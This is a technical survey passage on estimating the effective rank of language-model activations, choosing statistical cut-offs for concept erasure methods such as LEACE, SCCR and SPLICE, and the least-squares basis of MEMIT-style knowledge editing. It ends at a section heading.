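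Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, used singular values and 10 million activations per measurement. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank was about 2,520 for the attention output and 3,610 for the residual stream. They summarise their results as about 60% of the dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. Their appendix shows more variation in the middle layers of other models:

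| Model and text | Attention output | Feed-forward output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia 2.8B, mixed English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3 8B, code | 59% | 85% | 49% |
| Qwen3 4B, mixed English | 44% | 58% | 39% |

At the same layer of Qwen3 8B, the residual stream has about 3,140 effective dimensions on Chinese text and 2,000 on code, so a rank chosen on one kind of text may be quite wrong for another.

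A spectrum with an effective rank of 90% can still decline substantially. If the Llama spectra were exact power laws, the eigenvalue exponent would have to be about 1.2 for the attention output and 0.75 for the residual stream. Both exponents are within the range that other studies measured directly.

Alternative definitions give much smaller numbers. The *participation ratio* is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, so large eigenvalues dominate it. In a 250-million-parameter model with 6,144 feed-forward hidden units, Jha and Reagen found an average participation ratio of 80 and an entropy-based effective rank of 1,777, both computed from eigenvalues. When they widened the block, the effective rank grew almost in proportion and the participation ratio grew much more slowly, so most of the added directions had little variance. *Universal Properties of Activation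 Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effective rank of feed-forward activations is a smaller share of the dimension in larger models, so a percentage of d tuned on a small model is a poor guide for a large one.

### A few very large directions

The clearest gap in an activation spectrum is often between the first direction and the rest. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) measured the 1,024-dimensional hidden states halfway through Qwen3 0.6B and found that one direction accounted for 99.5% of the variance. The effective rank was 1.06 when computed from eigenvalues and about 120 when computed from singular values.

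This direction is an example of *massive activations*, a few enormous coordinates that appear at some input positions. When Wang rescaled every activation to the same length, the leading direction's share fell to 5.8% and the effective rank by eigenvalues rose to 309. The share could fall this far only if most of the direction's variance came from unusually long activations. If one position in each sampled text produced that variance, its activation would need to be about 155 times as long as the others.

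A rule that keeps 90%, 95% or 99% of the variance would select a single direction from the unscaled activations. After rescaling, keeping 95% took about 690 directions in the last layer of a version of the model with ordinary further training. Preprocessing can therefore matter more than the percentage. It also partly explains why the two studies disagree so much, because Wang, Ge and colleagues excluded activations of extreme length, in addition to using singular values.

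### No boundary lower down

Beyond the first few directions, none of these studies found a gap between used and unused directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, every singular value of the residual stream and of the feed-forward output was more than 1% of the largest. Attention outputs come closest to having a gap, because their spectrum falls faster at the end and only 74.7% of their singular values exceed 1% of the largest. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this drop to the matrix that maps the attention heads' outputs back into the residual stream.

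They also measured how much of the performance lost by zeroing the activations came back when they kept only the leading directions. Recovering 99% took 39.1% of the directions for the attention output, but 95.3% for the feed-forward output and 96.9% for the residual stream. The low-variance directions of the residual stream evidently contribute to performance, although whether variance is a good guide to importance is a separate question. The inputs that weight-editing methods are meant to protect also have nearly full rank.

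In a smooth power law with exponent α, the kth eigenvalue and the next differ by a fraction of about α/k. If α is 1.2, that is 12% at the tenth direction and 0.12% at the thousandth. *Spectral Lens* divides the spectrum into a leading part and a tail, but its window for the tail depends on the size of the model, and it leaves finding the boundary automatically to future work.

### Why a share of the variance is fragile

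A rule that keeps a fixed share of the variance can select very different numbers of directions for spectra that look similar. The table shows how many of 4,096 directions are needed if the spectrum is an exact power law.

| Exponent | 90% of variance | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,680 | 2,630 | 3,750 |
| 1.1 | 1,070 | 2,050 | 3,550 |
| 1.3 | 240 | 750 | 2,700 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 12 | 60 |

With an exponent of 1, the first k eigenvalues sum to about ln k + 0.577, so the total for 4,096 directions is 8.895. Each doubling of k adds about 0.693, or 7.8% of the total, so the last few percent are spread over a very large number of directions. Reaching 90% of the total requires ln k + 0.577 = 8.006, or k ≈ 1,680. Reaching 95% takes 1.56 times as many directions.

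With an exponent of 2, the infinite sum converges to π²/6, about 1.645, and the part beyond the kth term is about 1/k. Ten percent of the total is about 0.164, so six directions are enough to capture 90% of it.

Doubling the model's width d to 8,192 raises the 90% count from 1,680 to about 3,140 in the first case but leaves it at six in the second. Most of the measured exponents lie between about 0.6 and 1.3, where the rule is most sensitive to their value. Even within the range that Jha and Reagen report for feed-forward units, 1.1 to 1.3, the 90% count changes more than fourfold. An error of 0.1 in the exponent can therefore change the count as much as choosing 95% instead of 90%.

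### What a finite sample does to the eigenvalues

We have treated the eigenvalues as known so far, but they can only be estimated from a sample. Even if every direction has a true variance of 1, the sample eigenvalues will be unequal, because the leading eigenvector is whichever direction happened to vary most in the sample.

The *Marchenko–Pastur law* describes how unequal the sample eigenvalues become when the true variance is the same in every direction. Let σ² be that variance, and let c = d/n be the number of dimensions divided by the number of independent samples. If d and n are both large, the sample eigenvalues spread between σ²(1 − √c)² and σ²(1 + √c)². With 4,096 dimensions and 16,384 samples, c is 0.25 and √c is 0.5. If the true variance is 1, the sample eigenvalues then run from 0.25 to 2.25, a ninefold range that an analyst could easily mistake for structure.

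Now give one direction a larger variance ℓ and leave the others at 1. Its sample eigenvalue rises above the rest only if ℓ is greater than 1 + √c, which is 1.5 here. Below that limit, the largest sample eigenvalue stays at the noise edge of 2.25, and in the large-sample theory its eigenvector is perpendicular to the true direction. No cut-off on the eigenvalues can find such a direction. Above the limit, the sample eigenvalue is

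ℓ(1 + c/(ℓ − 1)),

and the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is

(1 − c/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + c/(ℓ − 1)).

For ℓ = 2, the sample eigenvalue is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, and the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. The direction is detectable, but 40% of the estimate's squared length is orthogonal to the true direction. On new inputs, the variance along the estimated direction would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, compared with 2.5 in the sample. Deleting the estimated direction would leave part of the true one and remove some unrelated information.

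### The Gavish–Donoho cut-off

A detectable direction may still not be worth keeping, because including its estimate adds noise as well as signal. In 2014, Matan Gavish and David Donoho derived a cut-off for recovering a low-rank matrix from a noisy copy. It is the singular value at which the harm from the added noise equals the benefit from the recovered signal. For a square n × n matrix with noise of standard deviation σ in every entry, the cut-off is (4/√3)σ√n.

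With c = 0.25, the cut-off is 1.76σ√n, where n is the number of samples. This corresponds to a covariance eigenvalue of 3.09, compared with the noise edge of 2.25. A direction needs a true variance of about 2.7 to reach the cut-off, so the direction with variance ℓ = 2 falls short. Dropping that direction gives a squared error of 1 per input, compared with 2 for keeping it.

If σ is unknown, the method estimates it from the median singular value, assuming that at least half of the directions are noise. The cut-off is then about 1.84 times the median for a matrix of this shape.

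The method minimises the error in reconstructing a signal, which is neither of the errors that matter in erasure and editing.

### Correlated tokens

The Marchenko–Pastur law, the detection limit and the Gavish–Donoho cut-off all assume independent samples, but activations from the same text are not independent. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measured how the correlation between tokens, the words or word pieces a model reads, changes with the distance between them. In a collection of simple stories, the correlation fell in proportion to distance to the power −0.88, with no sharp cutoff. *ShiftRAG* (2026) found that, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the covariance between the hidden states of different tokens generally rises with depth.

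Suppose, as an extreme case, that every activation in the sample of 16,384 occurs four times. Then only 4,096 samples are distinct, and c is 1. The noise eigenvalues run from 0 to 4 and the detection limit is 2, so the direction with variance 2 is no longer detectable. An analyst who still uses the edge for 16,384 independent samples would count about 590 noise eigenvalues as real structure.

Tokens from the same document are partly redundant, and how much information this loses differs between directions. A direction that encodes a document's language barely changes within the document, so 16 documents of 1,024 tokens each provide 16,384 tokens but only about 16 independent observations of that direction. Estimates are therefore least reliable for slow-changing properties such as language, topic and author, which are often the ones people want to erase.

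Reordering the tokens does not help, because the covariance does not depend on their order. *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) explicitly treats each token as an independent sample. This does not affect the covariance, but it makes any noise edge based on the number of tokens too low. Taking one position per document, as Li and colleagues did, removes most of the dependence but leaves a much smaller sample.

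### Power-law tails

The other two assumptions are that the noise has equal variance in every direction and that only a few directions rise above it. A power-law spectrum violates both. For example, an analyst might have 4,096 dimensions, 16,384 samples and an exponent of 1.2, and treat everything after the first 50 directions as noise. The average variance in this tail is 0.00033 relative to the first eigenvalue, which puts the detection limit at 0.00049. But the true variance exceeds that limit through the 568th direction. Counting those directions as signal lowers the average variance of the remaining tail, and therefore the limit, so the next round includes about 1,230 directions. The count stops growing only at about 2,140, more than half of the total.

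Huang and colleagues argue that a power-law tail behaves like flat noise in high dimensions, but their argument doesn't justify using the flat-noise detection limit on activations. They reason that as the dimension d grows, nearly all of the tail eigenvalues approach zero, and so does their average, so the differences between them vanish. However, the detection limit depends on ratios, and the ratio of the first tail eigenvalue to the average keeps growing, because the first eigenvalue stays fixed while the average shrinks.

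The median version of the Gavish–Donoho rule keeps roughly 600 of 4,096 directions when the sample spectrum falls as 1/k, and roughly 1,100 when it falls as 1/k². It keeps more directions from the steeper spectrum because the median is so low, even though that spectrum has its variance in far fewer directions.

In *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, Ettori (2026) compressed BERT by keeping only the directions whose eigenvalues exceeded the Marchenko–Pastur edge. The method initially set the noise variance to a quantile of the observed eigenvalues, and quantiles around the median worked best. When the spectrum follows a smooth power law, the choice of quantile largely determines the number of directions kept. With an exponent of 1.2 and c = 0.25, setting the noise variance to the median keeps about 1,040 of 4,096 directions, and setting it to the upper quartile keeps half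 as many. The compressed BERT-base had about 81% fewer parameters and slightly higher accuracy, but Ettori retrained the model after each reduction, so the result does not show that the deleted directions contained only noise.

A further problem is that extremely long activation vectors make the estimates depend on a few inputs. Paquette and colleagues note that estimating a covariance in d dimensions from heavy-tailed data can take on the order of d ln d samples instead of d. For 4,096 dimensions, that is about eight times as many samples, ignoring constants.

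### When the sample is large, and when it is too small

With enough data, sampling noise barely affects the eigenvalues. Wang, Ge and colleagues repeated a measurement on five separate sets of 10 million tokens. The effective rank varied by only 0.4 around a mean of 2,523, and no singular value varied by more than about 0.5%. If the tokens were independent, c would be 0.0004 and the detection limit would be only 2% above the noise level. With this much data, sampling noise is no reason to truncate a spectrum, so any reason must come from the purpose of the intervention.

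Eigenvectors are harder to estimate than eigenvalues when the spectrum is smooth. For n independent Gaussian samples and a spectrum that decays as a power law with exponent α, neighbouring eigenvectors start to mix heavily at a rank of roughly α√n. With 16,384 samples and an exponent of 1.2, that is around the 150th direction. Mixing is harmless between two directions that a method deletes or protects together, but at the cutoff it means that a different sample would lead the method to select different directions.

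Very small samples can make a spectrum look low-dimensional when it isn't. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) measured the covariance of gradients, not activations, in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. About 96, 100 and 107 directions captured 95% of the variance. Each estimate came from only 200 text prefixes, and a covariance matrix built from 200 samples cannot have more than 200 nonzero eigenvalues. The leading 128 directions also changed when the sample was split in half, and the paper does not present its counts as properties of the models.

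### Shrinkage and parallel analysis

*Shrinkage* corrects the eigenvalues without choosing a rank. The linear version, developed by Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf, averages the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix, which lowers large eigenvalues and raises small ones. It assumes independent samples without very heavy tails, but it does not need flat noise or a small number of strong directions. Linear shrinkage keeps the eigenvectors and their order the same, so it has no effect on a method that deletes a fixed number of leading directions, but it changes how many directions a variance-share rule selects.

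Nonlinear shrinkage corrects each eigenvalue separately. In the worked example, it would replace the eigenvalue 2.5 with an estimate of 1.6, the variance new inputs would have along the estimated direction. Nonlinear shrinkage suits methods that use the whole covariance matrix, such as LEACE, better than methods that require choosing how many directions to remove or protect.

*Parallel analysis*, which John Horn proposed in 1965, estimates the noise edge from the data. It shuffles each coordinate separately across the inputs, which destroys the correlations between coordinates but keeps each one's distribution, and then recomputes the eigenvalues. After many such shuffles, it keeps the leading directions whose original eigenvalues exceed most of the shuffled ones. The coordinates can have different variances and don't need to be Gaussian.

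The inputs still have to be interchangeable. Ordinary shuffling breaks the dependence between neighbouring tokens, which makes the noise edge too low. Shuffling whole documents as blocks reduces this error. A very strong direction makes the edge too high. In the worked example, a direction with a variance of about 4,100, spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, would double the variance of every coordinate and raise the shuffled noise edge from 2.25 to 4.5. A second direction with a true variance of 4 would have a sample eigenvalue of 4.33, below the new edge, so the analyst would miss it unless they first removed the strong one.

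## Deciding which concept directions are real

Concept erasure relies on a sample estimate of the cross-covariance, and this estimate nearly always has the largest possible rank. A label with 18 classes therefore seems to need 17 directions, even if the classes are assigned at random. For a concept described by many continuous coordinates, erasure based on the estimate can delete every direction in the representation.

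Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with synthetic images in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*. Two networks received different versions of each image and produced 64 activations each. The researchers used LEACE to erase everything the first network's activations shared with the second's. The two versions shared only four underlying factors, but LEACE deleted 63 or 64 of the 64 directions. An eraser that ignored weak correlations deleted two or three.

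### The correlation that pure noise produces

A *canonical correlation* is the correlation between the best-matched pair of directions in two sets of variables, such as activations and labels. With a single label, it is the correlation between the label and its best linear prediction from the activations. It can be large even when the activations and labels are unrelated.

Suppose 10,000 inputs have 4,096-dimensional activations and a random binary label. After subtracting its mean, the label is a list of 10,000 numbers that sum to zero, so it lies in a 9,999-dimensional space. The centered activation coordinates span 4,096 of those dimensions. Linear regression projects the label onto that span, and the squared correlation is the share of the label's squared length that falls inside it. Because the label is random, each dimension receives the same share on average. The expected squared correlation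 is therefore 4,096/9,999, or about 0.41, whatever the spectrum of the activations. This corresponds to a canonical correlation of about 0.64. For Gaussian activations, the squared correlation varies by only about 0.007 from sample to sample, so an analyst would find a canonical correlation of roughly 0.64 every time.

With several label coordinates, the noise correlations spread out around this value. If there are p activation coordinates, q label coordinates and n samples, and a = p/n and b = q/n, the largest squared correlation under pure noise is about

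(√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)))².

This limit follows from work by Kenneth Wachter in 1980 and plays the same role for correlations as the Marchenko–Pastur edge does for eigenvalues. For 18 random classes in the example above, all 17 correlations would lie between about 0.61 and 0.67, so none would look weak enough to discard.

Noise also affects which direction an eraser deletes. The table shows approximate values for one balanced binary concept, again with 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 samples. The last column is for a new probe trained on unlimited data.

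| True correlation | Correlation in the sample | Same predictor on new inputs | Best new probe after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The last column follows from the error in the estimated cross-covariance. In whitened coordinates, the squared length of the true cross-covariance equals the squared correlation, which is 0.09 in the third row. Sampling error adds about d/n = 0.41 to the squared length, spread over all directions. The squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.09/0.50, or 18%, so deleting the estimated direction leaves 82% of the squared correlation. Removing one direction is correct here, but the estimated direction is mostly wrong. With a million samples, the same erasure would leave a correlation of about 0.06.

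### Separating signal from noise

The most direct remedy is to shuffle the labels across inputs, recompute the canonical correlations and record the largest, then repeat this a few hundred times. A direction counts as real if its original correlation exceeds 95% of the recorded values. Each repetition takes little compute because shuffling changes only the cross-covariance, so the activations need whitening only once. If the property is constant within each document, the analyst should keep each document's labels together when shuffling, as in parallel analysis.

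Classical statistics has a formula for the same purpose. M. S. Bartlett's test from 1941 asks whether any real correlations remain after the first s. It computes

−(n − 1 − (p + q + 1)/2) Σ ln(1 − rᵢ²),

where the sum runs over the fitted correlations rᵢ after the first s, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with (p − s)(q − s) degrees of freedom. The analyst starts at s = 0 and increases s until the test no longer finds anything significant. That value of s is the number of real directions.

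Bartlett's test works well when n is much larger than p and q, which often isn't true of activations. In the example with a random binary label, it would falsely detect a correlation about 28% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Without Bartlett's correction, the factor in front is n − 1, and the test would do so nearly every time. An ordinary F-test from linear regression avoids the problem for a single label, and a permutation test is safer for several labels.

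Another option is to fit the directions on one part of the data and measure their correlations on another. If a direction is only noise, its held-out correlation averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.014 for 5,000 held-out inputs. In the third row of the table, the held-out correlation of 0.11 is more than seven standard deviations above zero, so the concept is clearly present. But 0.11 greatly understates the true correlation of 0.3, so held-out correlations are better for deciding whether a direction is real than for measuring its strength.

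Shrinkage stabilises the whitening step, usually by adding a constant (a *ridge*) to every variance. This lowers the fitted correlations, especially those that depend on directions with little variance. It does not change the rank of the cross-covariance, so every direction still seems necessary until the analyst also chooses a cut-off. For a binary concept, the ridge does not change which direction LEACE deletes, because that direction is the cross-covariance.

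### Removing only strongly shared directions

Shared Canonical Component Removal (SCCR), Tello Ayala and colleagues' method for auditing medical models, combines shrinkage with a cut-off. Doctors often work from a summary of the raw data, such as an outline of the blood vessels in an X-ray, but a model trained on the full image may predict better. The goal is to find what the model uses beyond the summary (the "expert view"). One network processes the raw data and another processes the expert view. SCCR deletes from the first network's activations the directions it strongly shares with the second, so the "concept" is the second network's whole vector of activations.

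SCCR first estimates the covariance of each network's activations and adds a ridge λ = ρm/(1 − ρ) to each estimate, where m is the average variance and ρ is a shrinkage weight between 0 and 1. The oracle approximating shrinkage formula sets ρ from the sample size and the spread of the eigenvalues, so the user does not have to choose it.

The method then whitens both sides of the cross-covariance, giving M = WₓΣxzW_z, where Wₓ and W_z are the inverse square roots of the two adjusted covariances. LEACE whitens only the activations it edits. With both sides whitened, the singular values of M lie between 0 and 1 and are the canonical correlations, apart from the effect of the ridge. SCCR deletes the directions whose singular values are at least the cut-off τ and undoes the whitening of the raw side. The resulting map has the same form as the LEACE formula but projects out only some of the columns.

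Tello Ayala and colleagues illustrate the difference with four independent factors, S, A, F₁ and F₂. The raw activations contain all four exactly, with variances of 2, 1, 0.01 and 0.02. The expert view contains S exactly, a noisy version of A that correlates with it at 0.7, and noisier versions of F₁ and F₂ with correlations of 0.3. The cross-covariance matrix is diagonal, with entries 2, 0.7, 0.003 and 0.006. Dividing each entry by the variance of its factor gives canonical correlations of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3.

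No diagonal entry is zero, so the cross-covariance has rank four, and the only linear map that makes it zero deletes all four factors. This would happen even with unlimited data. A cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7 deletes S and A and keeps both F factors. The table shows how much of each factor's variance a linear probe can recover after this deletion and after regression, which subtracts from each raw factor the part that can be predicted from the expert view.

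| Factor | Correlation with expert view | After LEACE | After regression | After SCCR, τ between 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A | 0.7 | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| F₁ | 0.3 | 0% | 91% | 100% |
| F₂ | 0.3 | 0% | 91% | 100% |

SCCR removes S and A and keeps the other two, as the paper intends, but that goal is debatable. At a correlation of 0.7, the expert view explains 49% of the variance of A. Deleting A also deletes the other 51%, which auditors might want to find. With the paper's usual cut-off of 0.4, SCCR can delete a direction even if the expert view explains only 16% of its variance.

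Tello Ayala and colleagues point out that deleting the top two canonical directions produces the same map as a cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7. So choosing a cut-off in SCCR still amounts to choosing a rank, although a correlation is easier to interpret than a number of directions. They also prove that a large enough sample gives the correct number of directions, provided no true correlation equals the cut-off. If a true correlation is close to the cut-off, different samples may give different ranks.

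The ridge makes the cut-off depend partly on variance. If a direction has variance v in both networks and both ridges equal λ, its correlation is multiplied by v/(v + λ). With a ridge of 0.01, the correlation for F₁ would fall from 0.3 to 0.15, and the correlation for A would barely change. The ridge is also larger in small samples. SCCR runs on small batches while the networks train and on a larger calibration set afterwards, so the user has to choose τ based on the calibration correlations.

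In the synthetic image experiment, the correlation for A was 0.95 and the cut-off was 0.4. On fixed activations, SCCR reduced a linear probe's recovery of A from 83% to 1%, while recovery of F₁ and F₂ stayed at about 69% and 63%. LEACE reduced all three to zero. But a probe that also used products of pairs of activations still recovered 66% of A after SCCR, so the method hid A only from linear probes.

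### The clinical experiments

In the largest clinical test, Tello Ayala and colleagues predicted which patients would stop taking antidepressants. They trained models on patients from one hospital and tested them on patients from three others, B, C and D. The expert view contained five psychiatric codes from each patient's records, plus age and demographic variables, while the raw view contained 256 codes and the same variables. The combined models use the expert view and what remains of the raw activations. The table shows the average AUC over four or five training runs.

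| Model | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert view only | 0.565 | 0.574 | 0.555 |
| Raw view only | 0.619 | 0.611 | 0.585 |
| Combined, nothing removed | 0.615 | 0.608 | 0.583 |
| Combined, τ = 0.70 | 0.616 | 0.606 | 0.580 |
| Combined, τ = 0.40 | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.578 |
| Combined, τ = 0.05 | 0.593 | 0.592 | 0.576 |
| Combined, LEACE | 0.564 | 0.574 | 0.554 |

After LEACE, adding the raw activations to the expert view no longer improved the model. With a cut-off of 0.4, adding them still gave nearly all of the original improvement. The AUC of a linear probe for psychiatric codes in the expert view fell from about 0.9 to between 0.64 and 0.69, so SCCR reduced the overlap considerably but did not achieve linear guardedness.

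The second test used skin images labelled as malignant or not. The expert view contained 45 of the 48 features that dermatologists had marked, such as colour and texture. In two training runs, adding the remaining raw activations lowered the cross-entropy loss by 0.073 and 0.051. But on images from a different collection, it raised the loss by 0.187 and 0.229, so the extra signal in the activations did not generalise. The paper describes the results as exploratory, and the test sets had both been examined during development.

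Crust, a feature left out of the expert view, may explain part of the benefit of the raw activations. Supplying the doctors' crust labels reduced that benefit more than supplying shuffled labels did, by 0.020 in the first run and 0.009 in the second. The confidence interval for the second run included zero.

The third test predicted coronary artery disease from X-ray images of blood vessels, with an outline of the vessels as the expert view. A cut-off of 0.1 removed four directions and a cut-off of 0.3 removed none. The remaining activations did not clearly improve on the expert view in either case. At higher cut-offs, the input the model relied on changed with the cut-off. Deleting the outline lowered the AUC by 0.261 at a cut-off of 0.5, and deleting the image lowered it by 0.387 at 0.7. Deleting the other input had almost no effect in each case. Because the networks train with SCCR in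 place, the cut-off can change what they learn as well as how much of it SCCR deletes.

### How the cut-off was set

Tello Ayala and colleagues recommend the smallest cut-off at which the combined model predicts as well as a model trained only on the raw data. In the antidepressant test, none of the three cut-offs in the table strictly meets this standard, and neither does removing nothing. The user therefore has to decide how large a loss to accept. At hospital B, accepting an AUC loss of up to 0.005 would rule out the 0.4 cut-off, while accepting a loss of up to 0.01 would allow it.

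The main experiments did not use this rule. The skin-image experiments used a cut-off of 0.4, fixed during earlier development. The paper also tests ten cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.90 on the antidepressant data, but says that this does not establish the best value for a new hospital.

None of these choices was based on an estimate of the noise. Wachter's formula gives a rough one, which is the largest correlation to expect between two unrelated sets of activations before adding a ridge.

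| Experiment | Coordinates in each network | Calibration samples | Largest noise correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 64 | 4,096 | 0.25 |
| Skin images | 32 | 965 | 0.36 |
| Antidepressants | 64 | 35,620 | 0.08 |

The same cut-off of 0.4 therefore had a different role in each experiment. For the skin images, it was barely above the noise. On the networks trained at 0.4, lowering the cut-off to 0.2 increased the number of deleted directions from two in one run and three in the other to ten in both, and the improvement in loss fell to −0.016 and 0.021. Some of the extra directions may have been noise, although the ridge makes the true noise level lower than 0.36. In the antidepressant data, correlations between 0.08 and 0.4 were almost certainly real, and SCCR kept them by design.

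One of the comparison methods, AJIVE, does estimate the noise. It first reduces each dataset to its highest-variance directions, then finds directions that the two datasets share and tests whether they match more closely than random directions would. This test cannot recover directions discarded in the first step. In the synthetic experiment, AJIVE found no shared directions when it kept two directions per network, and one shared direction when it kept four.

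### When the overlap is real

More data removes noise, but a concept can also have a real correlation with information that a model needs. In biographies, for instance, gender predicts profession because the proportion of men and women differs between jobs. A test for the number of real correlations cannot determine which part of such an overlap to delete.

Extra evidence about the source of the overlap can help. In *Measurement-Gated Provenance Attenuation for Frozen EEG Representations*, Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove traces of the recording equipment from a network that processes brain signals. The equipment is predictable partly because devices alter the signal and partly because different hospitals treat different people. They compared recordings of the same event under different measurement conditions, so that the brain activity cancelled out, leaving only the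 effect of the measurement. Singular value decomposition of these differences gave the directions their method was allowed to edit.

In a controlled test with a known measurement change, editing based on paired recordings reduced prediction of the source to near chance and left task performance unchanged. LEACE lowered the task AUC from 0.753 to 0.656 and barely reduced prediction of the source. The paired recordings show where to edit but not how many directions to include. Aimoldin and colleagues chose the number of directions by the share of energy retained or by performance on development data.

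Another approach is to keep the full removal rank and specify what the eraser must preserve. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, call their version SPLICE. It requires the projection P to satisfy two conditions,

PΣxz = 0 and PΣxy = Σxy,

where z is the concept to erase and y is the label for the task to preserve. The first condition guarantees linear guardedness, as in LEACE. The second keeps the covariance between the activations and the task label exactly as it was. Among the maps that satisfy both, SPLICE chooses the one that changes the activations least. A solution requires that the concept and the task have no whitened cross-covariance direction in common.

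In the French and German example, suppose the task is to recognise a topic that appears in the first three inputs but not the fourth. The activations' cross-covariance with the topic is (3.5, 2.5). SPLICE must delete the direction (1, 0) and preserve (3.5, 2.5), so it sends (x₁, x₂) to (1.4x₂, x₂). In each language, the activations become (7, 5) and (−7, −5). The mean squared change is 32, twice that of LEACE.

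Preserving the covariance does not preserve all the information about the topic. Before erasure, a linear regression explains 67% of the variance in the topic label. After SPLICE, it explains 33%, because the map makes the first coordinate an exact multiple of the second. LEACE and the orthogonal projection also leave 33%, since their outputs, (0.6x₂, x₂) and (0, x₂), contain only the information in x₂.

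The *kernel* of a projection is the set of directions it sends to zero. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections have the same kernel, linear models refitted without regularization after each projection make identical predictions, for any loss with a unique minimum. The information a refitted model loses therefore depends only on which directions the eraser deletes, not on how it rearranges the rest. SCCR can keep more information because it has a smaller kernel, but it leaves some of the concept readable.

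SPLICE can still help if the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in a large language model, or if the refitted classifier is regularized. Holstege and colleagues tested the second case by varying how often professors in a set of biographies were male, then testing on data in which gender and profession were unrelated. They report that SPLICE did less damage to the main task than other erasers with the same kernel. But SPLICE does not solve the sampling problem, because if noise has inflated the rank of Σxz, it must delete the noise directions too.

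### Whether the cut-off is a statistical or a value judgement

Choosing a cut-off is a statistical question up to the level that noise can produce. Permuting the labels can give an estimate of that level without deciding which directions matter. This is similar to the discrepancy principle for inverse problems, which stops fitting once the remaining error is as small as the noise. Above that level, the choice of cut-off depends on the purpose of the erasure.

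If the purpose is privacy, or fairness in the sense of hiding a group label, every real correlation leaks information about the label, so a direction should be kept only if its correlation is noise. For a balanced binary label and Gaussian activations, a remaining correlation of 0.4 lets a probe guess the label correctly about 67% of the time. A test can also miss a real correlation. In the example with 10,000 samples, it would usually miss a true correlation of 0.1, which would allow 54% accuracy. Collecting more data would make such correlations easier to detect, while raising the cut-off would only leave more of the concept in place.

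Amnesic probing also needs a cut-off at the noise level. Deleting noise directions damages the model in ways unrelated to the concept, and leaving in real concept directions makes the model seem to depend on the concept less than it does.

In an audit like that of Tello Ayala and colleagues, choosing a cut-off above the noise is a value judgement about how much overlap makes information redundant. With 35,620 patients, an auditor could justify a cut-off near 0.08 statistically, so choosing 0.4 reflects a preference for keeping weakly shared information. With 965 skin images, an auditor couldn't justify a cut-off much below 0.4 statistically, even if they preferred one.

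## Protecting existing knowledge by cutting the spectrum

Unlike concept erasure, which targets directions related to a concept, editing has to avoid the directions that existing knowledge uses. Editing methods usually identify these directions by their eigenvalues. AlphaEdit blocks changes along every direction whose eigenvalue exceeds a fixed cut-off. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the default cut-off protects old knowledge less than the method's penalties on the size of each edit and on disturbing earlier edits do.

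### Editing as least squares

These methods edit W, the second weight matrix of a feed-forward block. W takes the vector of the block's hidden activations, called a *key*, and outputs a *value*. In Llama 3 8B, a key has 14,336 coordinates. The key k at the last token of a subject's name encodes the subject and the relation being asked about, and the value Wk encodes the answer.

The editor first finds the layers that matter most for recalling facts. It adds noise to the activations, restores them one layer at a time, and checks which layers bring the answer back. It then uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the model give the new answer. Finally, it changes W so that the key produces this value.

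This last step is a least-squares problem. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the facts to change, and let V₁ hold their new values. Let K₀ hold keys from ordinary text, which represent the knowledge to preserve. The editor chooses the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term measures how far the edit falls short, and the second is the squared leakage. Let R = V₁ − WK₁ be the change in output that the edit requires. Setting the derivative to zero gives (ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ + ΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, so

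Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), uses this update. Nobody has a list of everything a model knows, so MEMIT estimates the second-moment matrix C, the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, and replaces K₀K₀ᵀ with λC. As *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains, λ sets how strongly the update retains old associations relative to new ones. For GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, MEMIT uses 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text and a λ of 15,000.

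*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) derives the formula by assuming only that W is already the least-squares fit to the old values, so W does not have to reproduce them exactly. MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. After changing each layer, it recomputes the keys and the remaining shortfall, because the change alters the activations of all later layers.

For a single fact, the update achieves a fraction s/(1 + s) of the required change, where s = kᵀC⁻¹k/λ. This fraction is large if much of the key lies in directions that ordinary text rarely uses. In the two-dimensional example, the new fact at (3, −1) has kᵀC⁻¹k = 0.85, so with λ = 1 the output rises by 0.46 instead of 1. As λ approaches zero, the update approaches (0.26, −0.21), which achieves the full rise with a mean squared leakage of 1.18. This is the lowest leakage possible for the full rise,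 compared with 1.25 when the leading eigenvector is completely protected.

### From a penalty to a forbidden subspace

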